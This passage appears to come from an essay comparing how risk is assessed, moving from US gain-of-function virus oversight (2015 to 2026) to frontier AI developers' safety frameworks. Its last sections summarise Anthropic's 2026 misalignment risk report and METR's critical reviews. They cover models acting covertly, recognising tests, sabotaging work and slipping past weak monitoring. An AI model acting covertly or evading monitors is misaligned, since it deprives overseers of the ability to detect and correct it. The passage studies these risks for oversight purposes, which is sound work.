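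The board first had to define a good assessment, and in May 2015 it unanimously approved NSABB's *Framework for Risk and Benefit Assessments of GOF Research* (2015). By then NIH had hired Gryphon Scientific, a policy analysis firm in Maryland, to do the work. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* reports that the work cost $1.1 million and that the draft was 1,001 pages long. NIH also commissioned an ethical analysis from Michael Selgelid, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia. The National Academies, a private body that advises the government on science, held public meetings in December 2014 and March 2016.

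| Reviewer | Who appointed | Who paid | Career stake | Control of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board (NSABB) | The government | The government, through NIH | Many members worked in the life sciences | Open meetings and public comment, under federal law |
| Gryphon | NIH | NIH | No virus research of its own, but a government contractor | Draft made public before the board decided |
| National Academies | The government asked it to hold the meetings | NIH and two foundations, for the second meeting | Speakers included people on both sides | Published its own summaries |
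| Selgelid | NIH | NIH | None in virology | Made public in 2015, then in a journal |

No reviewer was independent of NIH in all four respects. The arrangement was still better than Brookhaven's or CERN's, because the people who did the main calculation had careers that did not depend on the experiments. Gryphon's analysts also showed they could disagree with their client. When the board met in May 2016, three of them spoke as members of the public, and the firm's lead investigator, Rocco Casagrande, said the board's draft did not fit his findings on viruses that evade immunity.

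Gryphon was less independent in its sources of information. Casagrande (2016) explained in a summary for the board, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, that only the researchers knew details such as how often they ran ferret experiments and how many animals they infected, so Gryphon had to ask them. The board's working group later complained that the study did not always make clear how reliable the interview information was.

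The public meetings had some effect. The working group added a recommendation for an outside advisory body after the second Academies symposium, according to the minutes of the May meeting (NSABB, 2016).

In *Gain-of-Function Research*, the published version of his analysis, Selgelid (2016) proposed placing each study on a spectrum from most to least acceptable, rather than sorting studies into permitted and forbidden ones. A study ranks higher if it addresses an important question, if its expected benefits outweigh its risks, and if researchers have reduced those risks and can manage what remains. He also considered whether the benefits and risks are shared fairly and whether the decision is democratic. A spectrum suits experiments that differ so much, but officials still have to decide how far down it they will fund.

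### Comparing altered viruses with natural ones

Gryphon treated the risk from accidents as the product of three quantities. The first was the chance that an accident infects someone outside containment, which the analysts estimated by mapping the sequences of human errors and equipment failures that could lead to an infection. The second was the chance that the infection grows into an outbreak that escapes local control. They estimated this with a model in which each patient infects a random number of others, and many outbreaks die out by chance or because health officials isolate the sick. The third was the number of illnesses and deaths in a global outbreak, which they estimated with standard epidemic models that track people as they go from susceptible to infected, and then recover or die. Where an input was uncertain, they ran the calculation many times with different values.

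They then compared the result for an altered virus with the result for an unmodified strain. Write a for the rate of accidental infections, s for the chance that one spreads out of control, and d for the deaths that follow. If the subscript 1 marks the altered virus and 0 the natural one, the comparison is

(a × s₁ × d₁) ÷ (a × s₀ × d₀) = (s₁ × d₁) ÷ (s₀ × d₀)

Nobody knew the accident rate, but it cancels out when the risk from an altered virus is compared with the risk from a natural one, because a worker will overfill a tube about as often whichever virus is inside. It fails to cancel only if the alteration makes a worker's infection more likely. Gryphon found one trait that did this to a significant degree, the ability to grow to higher concentrations than natural viruses reach.

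The main findings were these:

- A flu virus that spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain. No other combination of traits would be riskier than the 1918 pandemic virus.
- Natural bird flu viruses spread too poorly between people to cause a global outbreak. Making them more transmissible was the only change that raised their risk.
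- The natural SARS and MERS viruses had a minimal chance of causing a pandemic. A modest increase in transmissibility would change this for SARS, while MERS would need a large one.
- Higher-level containment made a large difference. Work with pandemic flu at biosafety level 3 was about a tenth as likely to cause an infection as work with seasonal flu at level 2. For the SARS virus the figure was 3%.

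The bird flu finding supports the critics of the ferret experiments, which were meant to produce the one change that Gryphon considered dangerous. But Casagrande said it was impossible to translate greater spread between ferrets into a specific increase among people, so the study could not show how dangerous the existing viruses were. Covid-19 later showed how much harm a more transmissible relative of the SARS virus could do, whatever its origin.

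Gryphon also looked at deliberate harm. If someone covertly infected a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years, the risk would match that from accidents, because laboratory workers, unlike the public, are under medical surveillance. Casagrande concluded that security deserved as much attention as safety.

The clearest benefit came from the routine work of making seasonal flu viruses grow better for vaccine production, which had no substitute. Some coronavirus experiments were also the only way to create animal models of the disease. Fouchier and Kawaoka had emphasised better surveillance of bird flu, but that benefit remained in dispute. The board's working group noted that fully realising it would require other advances first.

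### Why there was no absolute figure

After the study ended, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) wrote in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that NIH had asked Gryphon to measure the absolute risk of an accident, but Gryphon had to settle for relative risk because too much information was missing.

Most of the missing information concerned human error, which the analysts considered the main source of risk. In their model of one type of accident, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. They found only one source that measured error rates directly in biological settings, a study of bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. They took most of their figures from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents, and the number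 of its high-containment laboratories was unknown.

Gryphon did offer a rough absolute estimate. It knew of no infections over 20 years in about 100 laboratories, most of which worked with seasonal flu. It assumed that three had gone unreported, and concluded that accidents in all these laboratories together might start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

Lynn Klotz, who had already criticised Fouchier's estimate, used these numbers to calculate expected deaths. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, started with three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.15% a year. He multiplied this by 0.03, Gryphon's factor for a SARS laboratory, on the assumption that work with altered bird flu would be equally careful. Gryphon's model gave seasonal flu about a 2% chance of spreading from an infected worker into a local outbreak, and such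 an outbreak about a 20% chance of becoming a pandemic, which makes 0.4% overall. For one laboratory in one year, the chance of a pandemic is therefore

0.0015 × 0.03 × 0.004 = 1.8 × 10⁻⁷

A pandemic that infected a quarter of the world and killed 5% of those infected would cause about 90 million deaths, so the expected toll is about 16 deaths per laboratory-year. That is roughly a hundredth of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate and more than 300 times the highest figure implied by Fouchier's estimate.

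Klotz thought the true toll might be 50 times higher, because one infected researcher could start a pandemic without a local outbreak first. That correction goes too far, because it drops the 2% step in which Gryphon's model allows for isolating and monitoring exposed workers, and so assumes that these measures achieve nothing. But his basic figure could easily be too low. If altered bird flu infected workers as readily as pandemic flu does, Gryphon's factor would be 0.10 instead of 0.03, and the toll would rise to about 55.

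He also objected to Gryphon stating risk as the number of years between disasters, which can make a dangerous activity sound safe. It can also be confusing, as a mistake in his own example shows. He wrote that ten laboratories working for ten years would have a "return period" of 55,600 years, but he had inverted the risk for the whole decade instead of the risk per year. The correct figure is 556,000 years, though the mistake doesn't change the expected deaths.

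Some of his other complaints are harder to answer. Gryphon's chapter on accidents left out the CDC's infection records for dangerous pathogens and the agency's own accidents of 2014, and the chapter often gave no source for its data. Outsiders had less than a month to comment on a thousand pages before the board's January meeting.

### Riskier than what?

The board's working group pointed out that a tenfold increase in a tiny risk may not matter, while a small increase in a large risk may matter a great deal. Differences of about twofold could simply reflect uncertainty in the data.

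For pandemic flu, Gryphon compared altered viruses with the 1918 strain, which killed tens of millions of people. Few alterations look serious by that comparison. According to the working group, Gryphon chose the 1918 virus because it represented the greatest risk from influenza, but also an acceptable one, since the government already allowed research on it. The comparison therefore sets a threshold for acceptable risk that nobody had agreed to. Like the asteroid test for colliders, it uses one existing risk to justify another. It is somewhat more defensible, because people had at least chosen to permit work on the 1918 virus, but they did so without an absolute estimate of its danger, and Gryphon could not supply one either.

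Ritterson and Casagrande acknowledged that without absolute numbers, the acceptable baseline risk remained unresolved and distracted from the policy questions. They thought better data would help, and suggested spending $5 million a year on biosafety research, about a tenth of 1% of the budget of NIH's infectious disease institute. They also wanted a national system for reporting accidents and near misses, like the one American aviation set up after a 1974 crash that killed 92 people. Another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached the rest of the industry. Better data could replace Gryphon's guess about infections, although people would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

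Gryphon expressed risks as relative numbers of illnesses and deaths, but it described benefits in words, without estimating how likely they were or how many lives they might save. The working group concluded that "no direct comparison of risk to benefit" was possible for a proposed project.

### What the board recommended

The board considered several approaches, including a precautionary one that would restrict experiments unless researchers showed they were safe, and a permissive one that would allow them until someone showed a significant risk. It chose a mixture, with strict review for a small class of experiments and rules that officials could revise as they learned more.

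The pause had applied to three kinds of virus if an experiment made them either more transmissible or more harmful. The board's "gain-of-function research of concern" could involve any pathogen, but only if the result was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. This threshold for extra scrutiny is defined by the type of pathogen produced rather than by the probability of a disaster.

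In May 2016 the board met to finalise seven recommendations:

1. Give research of concern an additional review by experts from several disciplines before funding it, and continue to oversee it afterwards.
2. Use an outside advisory body, open to the public, to examine how the policy is working.
3. Adapt the policy over time, and consider collecting data on laboratory accidents.
4. Build the new oversight into existing rules where possible.
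5. Look for ways to cover all such research in the United States or by American companies, whoever pays for it.
6. Strengthen laboratory safety and security generally.
7. Work with other countries.

The board also accepted that some studies should not go ahead, but it declined to list them and instead proposed eight principles for funding decisions. One required that a project's potential benefits justify its risks. But the working group had just said that nobody could compare the two directly, so reviewers would have to rely on judgement. At the May meeting, Tyler John, a bioethicist at NIH speaking as a member of the public, suggested requiring researchers to obtain an independent risk assessment and include its cost in the project. This would have placed the burden of proof on the researchers, but it did not become one of the recommendations.

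### The 2017 framework

In January 2017, the White House issued guidance based on the board's work, called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight, or P3CO. HHS adopted its own version on 19 December, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. The HHS framework applied to research expected to create, transfer or use an "enhanced" potential pandemic pathogen, meaning one that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent. Natural strains did not count as enhanced, and the framework generally excluded surveillance and vaccine development.

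A project had to meet eight criteria, which closely followed the board's principles.

| What had to be true | Who mainly had to make or judge the case |
|---|---|
| Independent experts find the research scientifically sound | Peer reviewers |
| The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic | Applicant, then HHS reviewers |
| The potential benefits to society justify the risks | Applicant, then HHS reviewers |
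| No equally effective and less risky method can answer the same question | Applicant, then HHS reviewers |
| The researchers and their institution can work safely and respond to accidents | Applicant and institution |
| The researchers will communicate the results responsibly | Applicant |
| The type of funding allows continuing oversight | Funding agency |
| The research is ethically justifiable | HHS reviewers |

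In this review, the burden of proof was on those who wanted to proceed, because failing any criterion was a reason to refuse funding. This was a bigger change than the pause had made, and neither RHIC nor the LHC faced a comparable requirement. But the funding agency, usually NIH, decided which projects to send to HHS for review and made the final funding decision after receiving HHS's advice. An experiment had to meet the criteria only if the agency predicted, before the work began, that it would produce an enhanced pathogen.

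The HHS reviews drew on wider expertise than ordinary peer review. In *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research*, Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo (2025) describe, from their own experience of these reviews, a multidisciplinary board that included a bioethicist. But the reviewers worked inside the department that paid for the research.

One of the board's principles was to fund research only on pathogens that could arise naturally, so that researchers would not create a danger nature was unlikely to produce. HHS changed the test to whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, which it could be partly because a laboratory had made it.

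The criterion about safer methods was also weaker than it looks, because the framework compared only methods of answering "the same question". Even Lipsitch and Inglesby had conceded that some questions have no safer method. Evans (2018) argued in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* that the criterion overlooked different experiments that serve the same values. If the purpose is to save lives in a pandemic, the alternatives include the treatments and surveillance that Lipsitch and Inglesby favoured.

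The framework set no numerical limit on risk. It covered only research funded by HHS, although the board had hoped to reach privately funded work too. The proposed accident database had also been dropped. In March 2017, Ritterson and Casagrande noted that the White House guidance did not address the database, and they feared that the idea was losing momentum.

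## 2018 to 2026: gain-of-function review in practice

From December 2017, when the HHS framework took effect, until 2024, only four projects went through its special review. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *High Risk Research* (2026) that NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year in that period on a short list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. Perhaps few of them would have made a pathogen more dangerous, so the small number of reviews does not prove that NIH missed cases. But reviewers rarely applied the framework's eight criteria, which put the burden of proof on researchers.

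### Four projects in seven years

An HHS agency, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), coordinated the reviews. ASPR's *Research Reviews* gives these outcomes:

| Year referred | Subject | Reviewers' advice | What NIH did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | Acceptable with changes | Funded it |
| 2018 | Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | Acceptable with changes | Funded it |
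| 2019 | Part of a network of influenza research centres | Work on enhanced pathogens not acceptable as proposed | Funded only the rest |
| 2024 | Not public | Work on enhanced pathogens not acceptable as proposed | Funded none of it |

Both approved projects dated from 2013, and the funding pause had interrupted them. By this account, the reviewers approved no other enhancement work, which is stricter than the framework's critics might expect.

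An earlier audit, GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), gives a different account of the 2019 case. It says the reviewers found the project acceptable with extra safeguards, and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. By this account, the reviewers would have allowed the risky part that the other account says they blocked. Outsiders cannot tell which is right, because HHS does not publish proposals it declines to fund.

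The count of four referrals may also understate the framework's effect. When a committee at NIH's infectious disease institute decided that a proposal needed the special review, the researchers could undergo the review, remove the risky work, or submit a new proposal. Some may have dropped experiments that way, and HHS did not publish how often it happened.

### The funder as gatekeeper

All four referrals came from the infectious disease institute, which funds more of this research than any other part of NIH. A program officer there looked for proposals that might fall under the framework, and the institute's own committee decided which ones to refer.

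This double role, as funder and gatekeeper, became the main complaint about the framework. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that some researchers wanted an independent agency to decide on risky experiments. The objection does not depend on anyone at NIH having acted in bad faith, because reviewers who see only what the funder sends them cannot find out what it overlooked.

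The referral rule also left much to judgement. An agency had to refer research that it "reasonably anticipated" would involve an enhanced pathogen. One expert told GAO that the phrase could mean "more likely than not" to some people and "certain" to others. HHS and CDC officials admitted that a clearer definition would help. NIH officials called the rule well defined, although their infectious disease institute had written extra guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases.

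A grant to the EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation that studied bat coronaviruses, shows how much the definitions mattered. NIH officials told GAO that the framework did not apply because nobody had shown that these newly found viruses could infect people, so they did not count as potential pandemic pathogens. They also did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to humans. NIH later saw a risk in a progress report and ordered certain work to stop if the altered viruses grew better than natural ones by a set amount. The officials' first reason fits the purpose of the review poorly, because nobody can show that a newly discovered virus infects people until someone studies it. The framework was therefore least likely to cover the viruses that scientists had not yet studied.

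HHS also kept its reviewers' identities and qualifications secret, and it did not explain how they applied the criteria. The chair of the review group said confidentiality protected members, and officials said some staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. HHS added that openness about proposals could expose researchers' intellectual property. These are good reasons to withhold names and unpublished ideas, but weaker reasons to withhold the group's mix of expertise. Without that information, GAO could not tell whether the reviewers were qualified.

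Agency officials defended the double role by saying that the National Security Council had concluded, while the White House was preparing its 2017 guidance, that only a funding agency could legally decide on an award and its conditions. They also pointed to the internal committees that handled referrals. GAO lists independence among its tests of effective oversight, but it did not fault the framework for lacking it. It found shortcomings in the ability to perform reviews and in transparency. In the two projects GAO examined, NIH had followed the reviewers' advice and added their conditions to the grants.

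### What the auditors and advisers wanted in 2023

In January 2023, GAO recommended that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" and tell the public more about its reviewers and how they worked. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and it had not done either by December 2025. The department's inspector general said in a separate report that NIH needed to improve its own oversight (covered in Fera 2023, *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research*).

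The biosecurity board (NSABB) reviewed the framework at the same time, again at NIH's request. In its draft, the board proposed that the rules cover pathogens that were only moderately transmissible or moderately lethal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. The board was correcting its own advice, since the stricter 2017 threshold came from its 2016 report. It also found that NIH referred few projects for closer scrutiny, reports *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an article by U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns on the issue.

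Neither review closed the gap in oversight of privately funded work, and White House officials could not tell GAO how much enhanced-pathogen research private money supported. The select agent rules apply regardless of who funds the work, but they rely on a list that can miss new threats. The Covid-19 virus was not on the list in January 2023, because listing it would have slowed testing and treatment, and the law allowed emergency exemptions for only 60 days. As a result, the list did not cover a hybrid of two Covid-19 strains that researchers at Boston University described in October 2022.

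### Covid-19 and the 2024 policy

Nobody has settled whether the Covid-19 virus reached people from animals or through a laboratory accident. None of the literature GAO reviewed for its 2026 audit identified an outbreak that definitely resulted from gain-of-function research. One of the eight experts GAO interviewed thought such research had caused the pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt". Another considered a laboratory accident possible but found other explanations plausible too.

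The suspicion was enough to change the rules. According to PolicyRisk's *Federally-funded Research with Enhanced Pathogens of Pandemic Potential*, Congress told the White House science office in late 2022 to set a single federal policy on research with enhanced pathogens by 29 December 2023 and to review it at least every four years. The policy came out in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed it to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded work in Wuhan on bat viruses only distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19.

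The new policy merged the rules for enhanced pathogens with older ones for "dual-use" research, whose results someone could misuse to cause harm. More studies would need special review, though fewer than the government had proposed the year before. Research on extinct pathogens would get the closest scrutiny, and the rules gave more weight to dangers to crops and animals.

Lipsitch, who had campaigned for stricter rules since 2014, gave the policy an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance, but Zimmer and Mueller reported he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky research. Researchers still bore the burden of proof, now for a wider range of experiments. The government departments that fund the work kept their authority over it and would still conduct the highest-level reviews themselves.

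### The 2025 order

The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump signed an executive order on the safety and security of biological research, and NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy. NIH also announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would take no new applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research".

In June NIH applied the order to existing projects. According to a University of Maine notice, NIH would end support for such research by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or in countries without adequate oversight, and would suspend all other such research at least until a new policy was in force. The definition covered research on any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease, if the research made it more harmful or more transmissible.

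NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The 2014 pause had affected about half as many projects. Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the halted work was on antibodies and had no direct connection with the pathogen. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts had already called the order vague and too broad, while Lipsitch gave it cautious support.

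The order shifted the burden of proof much further than the 2017 framework had. Under the framework, a researcher could win approval by showing that the benefits justified the risks. The order stopped the work first, and researchers had to wait for officials to write the rules under which they could argue for restarting it. No outside body gained authority, because NIH decided which of its projects met the definition.

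Members of Congress proposed to change that. A Senate bill introduced in February 2025 would have barred federal research grants to institutions that do certain gain-of-function work. Two bills introduced in March, one in each chamber, would have created an independent board to review and approve federal funding for high-risk life sciences research. Of the proposals since 2014, the board came closest to taking the decision away from the funder.

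### A ban with a definition

The White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines as research that is capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences" and that aims at, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, changing which hosts it infects, helping it resist treatment or immunity, and recreating an extinct agent. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life.

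A wider class, "potential" dangerous research, covers work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes. An agency may fund this work only after a new independent body has reviewed it and confirmed that it does not meet the definition of dangerous research.

| | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Potential pandemic pathogens that someone has enhanced | Any biological agent able to harm people, animals, plants or the environment |
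| Who first decides whether a project needs special review | The funding agency | The researcher and institution, in writing; the agency then checks |
| Outside check on that decision | None | The review body may audit up to 25% of "no" answers each year |
| Reviewers | HHS kept their names secret | The body must provide names and confirm that members have no conflicts of interest |
| Force of the reviewers' advice | Not binding | Not binding |
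| Can benefits justify a dangerous enhancement? | Yes | Not once the work meets the definition |

The audit power partly fixes the old framework's worst flaw, because reviewers can now look for cases that nobody referred to them. Researchers must also keep checking their own work. If it may have come to meet the definition of dangerous research, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that makes a false statement or fails to report can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

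These rules shifted the burden of proof again. Researchers must now vouch that their work is not dangerous before they can get any funding, and an official at their institution certifies this under penalty of law. Under a footnote, officials should weigh a study's contribution to vaccines and treatments against its possible harm. But the ban has no exceptions for research that meets the definition, whatever its benefits, so officials can weigh them only while deciding whether the study meets it.

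That makes a great deal depend on words that the policy only partly defines. The policy improves on "reasonably anticipated" by specifying that an experiment has the "potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". But it doesn't specify how much more likely a "substantial risk" is, even though that term separates work that needs review from work that no agency may fund. The rules on safeguards add to the confusion. The policy allows potential dangerous research after review, but its definition of a risk mitigation plan states that it is not a plan for allowing such research.

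Lipsitch told *Science* that the "error bars" on how officials might apply the policy ran from too permissive to too restrictive (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the government meant to "put a chill" on all infectious disease research. Her claim about motive is hard to test, but a chill is likely, because scientists who face a five-year ban for misjudging an undefined risk have good reason to avoid research that comes close to it.

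*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from HHS's ASPR, calls the policy "a single, clear standard" and says it is not meant to hinder basic or applied research. The American Society for Microbiology replied that the banned categories were so broad that they would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead.

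Experts still disagree about how much benefit the ban gives up. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 audit, four said gain-of-function research had helped produce vaccines and treatments, and four disagreed. The policy includes no calculation of the benefits or the risks. It also undermines Gryphon's benchmark for acceptable risk, the 1918 flu virus, because it now gives recreating that virus as an example of banned research.

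Private research remains mostly outside the rules. Institutions that take federal life sciences money must report dangerous research that others pay for, but those that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The White House acknowledged that stopping all such work in the United States would require new legislation. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, is also exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

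### Waiting for the review body

The new Independent Third-Party Review Body is more independent than its predecessor, but less so than its name suggests. The funding agencies set it up, and its members include government officials. ASPR plans to protect its independence by running it through a federally funded research centre, a separate organisation that works for the government. The body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details. But the agency that would fund the research still makes the final decision, as it did in 2017.

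The agencies had 90 days to establish the body, until 18 October 2026, and 120 days to issue guidance to institutions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said the suspensions would end only when both were in place. In early December, seven weeks after the first deadline, ASPR's website listed no reviews under the new policy and still said details of the body would follow "at a later date".

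## 2023 to 2026: how frontier AI developers assess catastrophic risk

NIH could suspend virus experiments because it funded them. Private companies fund the training of frontier AI models, so no agency can stop that training by withholding a grant. The companies decide whether to train a model, whether their own staff may use it and whether to release it. They also write the main assessments of whether the model could cause a catastrophe.

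### Rules the developers wrote

Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) are three of the leading developers. Each has a safety framework, a published policy on how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic released its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

These frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stricter safeguards. A typical one is the ability to give a person with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. Such a threshold describes what a model can do, much as the American definition of an enhanced pathogen describes what a pathogen can do. It doesn't set an acceptable probability of catastrophe, which Kent wanted people to agree on beforehand.

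Once a model reaches a threshold, its developer is supposed to show that the safeguards are good enough. One way is to write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In principle, this puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, but they make their case to their own management.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the process. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. OpenAI reserved the right to relax these requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

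The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a review of the safety case before release once a model reaches a "critical capability level". For some abilities related to AI research, it also calls for this review before large-scale use inside the company. Both frameworks allow outside experts to take part, but neither lets an outsider stop a release.

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if safeguards fell behind. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that the third version abandons the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, because nobody in 2023 knew which tests would matter in 2026. But outsiders cannot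 rely on a commitment that a company can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient.

The thresholds have also changed. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought a developer should have to meet a higher standard before changing its own rules.

### Eight claims about misalignment

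A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the catastrophic risk from its own models. Anthropic tried out the format in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released it with two reviews, one internal and one by METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents.

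The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the report that Anthropic published on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model having aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. Anthropic deserves credit for making its wording less reassuring when the evidence worsened, whereas CERN's assurances had grown firmer from one document to the next.

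The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) mainly concerns two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. Its argument has eight claims, which in plainer words are these:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about will probably do little harm.
3. It is very unlikely that a model has a severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects its behavior everywhere.
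4. Undiscovered misalignment that appears only in certain contexts will probably do little harm.
5. Safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe from the known kind or the context-dependent kind.
6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from the kind that affects a model's behavior everywhere.
7. The analysts have considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
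8. The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

The sixth claim is weak. Anthropic would not be confident of containing one of these models if it were severely and pervasively misaligned, so the case against the worst outcome depends mostly on the first and third claims.

Four arguments support the third claim, based on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, the way it trained the new models, and its tests of the finished models. Anthropic rates undiscovered misalignment as "unlikely" on two of these grounds and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two, and concludes that it is "very unlikely" overall. Combining the ratings this way is valid if the arguments are independent, but they overlap. The record of earlier models and the tests of new ones are both reassuring only if Anthropic's researchers can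 recognise a misaligned model. Calogero made the same complaint about multiplying the small probabilities in the strangelet argument.

Anthropic acknowledges much of this. Its list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies change suddenly as they grow. The report also includes an assessment of its argument by Claude, which is far from an independent review because Anthropic built Claude.

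The public could not have used any of this to influence the decision to start using the models. Anthropic reviews a new model internally before its staff may use it. METR published its pre-release findings on Mythos 5 in June, and the full argument came out two months later.

### Why METR agreed

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, which would keep the risk low whatever the models' aims, and gave much less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training.

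They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The second criticism is more serious, because a method that would rate the risk "low" in both safe and dangerous situations provides hardly any evidence about which one we are in. Tegmark and Bostrom had found the same fault in treating our survival as proof that the vacuum is stable.

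METR's reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who carefully read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, and could not have known this until METR published its review.

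So METR doubted both that Anthropic could show its models were well aligned and that its monitoring was as good as it looked. The conclusion therefore rests mostly on the models' limited capability, and that support weakens with each new model. It also requires an upper bound on what a model can do, which is hard to establish. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound, but could not establish one. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR still judged it "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread detailed instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research.

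In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were rising fast and getting harder to measure. The same month, METR examined another part of Anthropic's August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk in July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

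METR had once before accepted a conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of the February report, where Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used its models. The sample was small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

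These reviews are useful, and far more critical than anything CERN's Scientific Policy Committee published. They also show that the official argument contributed little to the reviewers' confidence. When reviewers found the conclusion acceptable, it was often for reasons outside the document.

### On Anthropic's terms

METR is partly independent of Anthropic. Anthropic chooses its reviewers, but it doesn't seem to pay METR for at least some of the work, since METR (2026) describes its September evaluation of a later model, Mythos 5.1, as done under an "unpaid agreement". The reviewers called their October review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal report.

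Control over publication has varied from one assessment to the next.

| METR's assessment | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Joint report on four developers, early 2026 | Access to internal models | No right of approval |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Could review and edit it |
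| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it |
| Reviews of automated research, November 2026 | A private version of the risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information |

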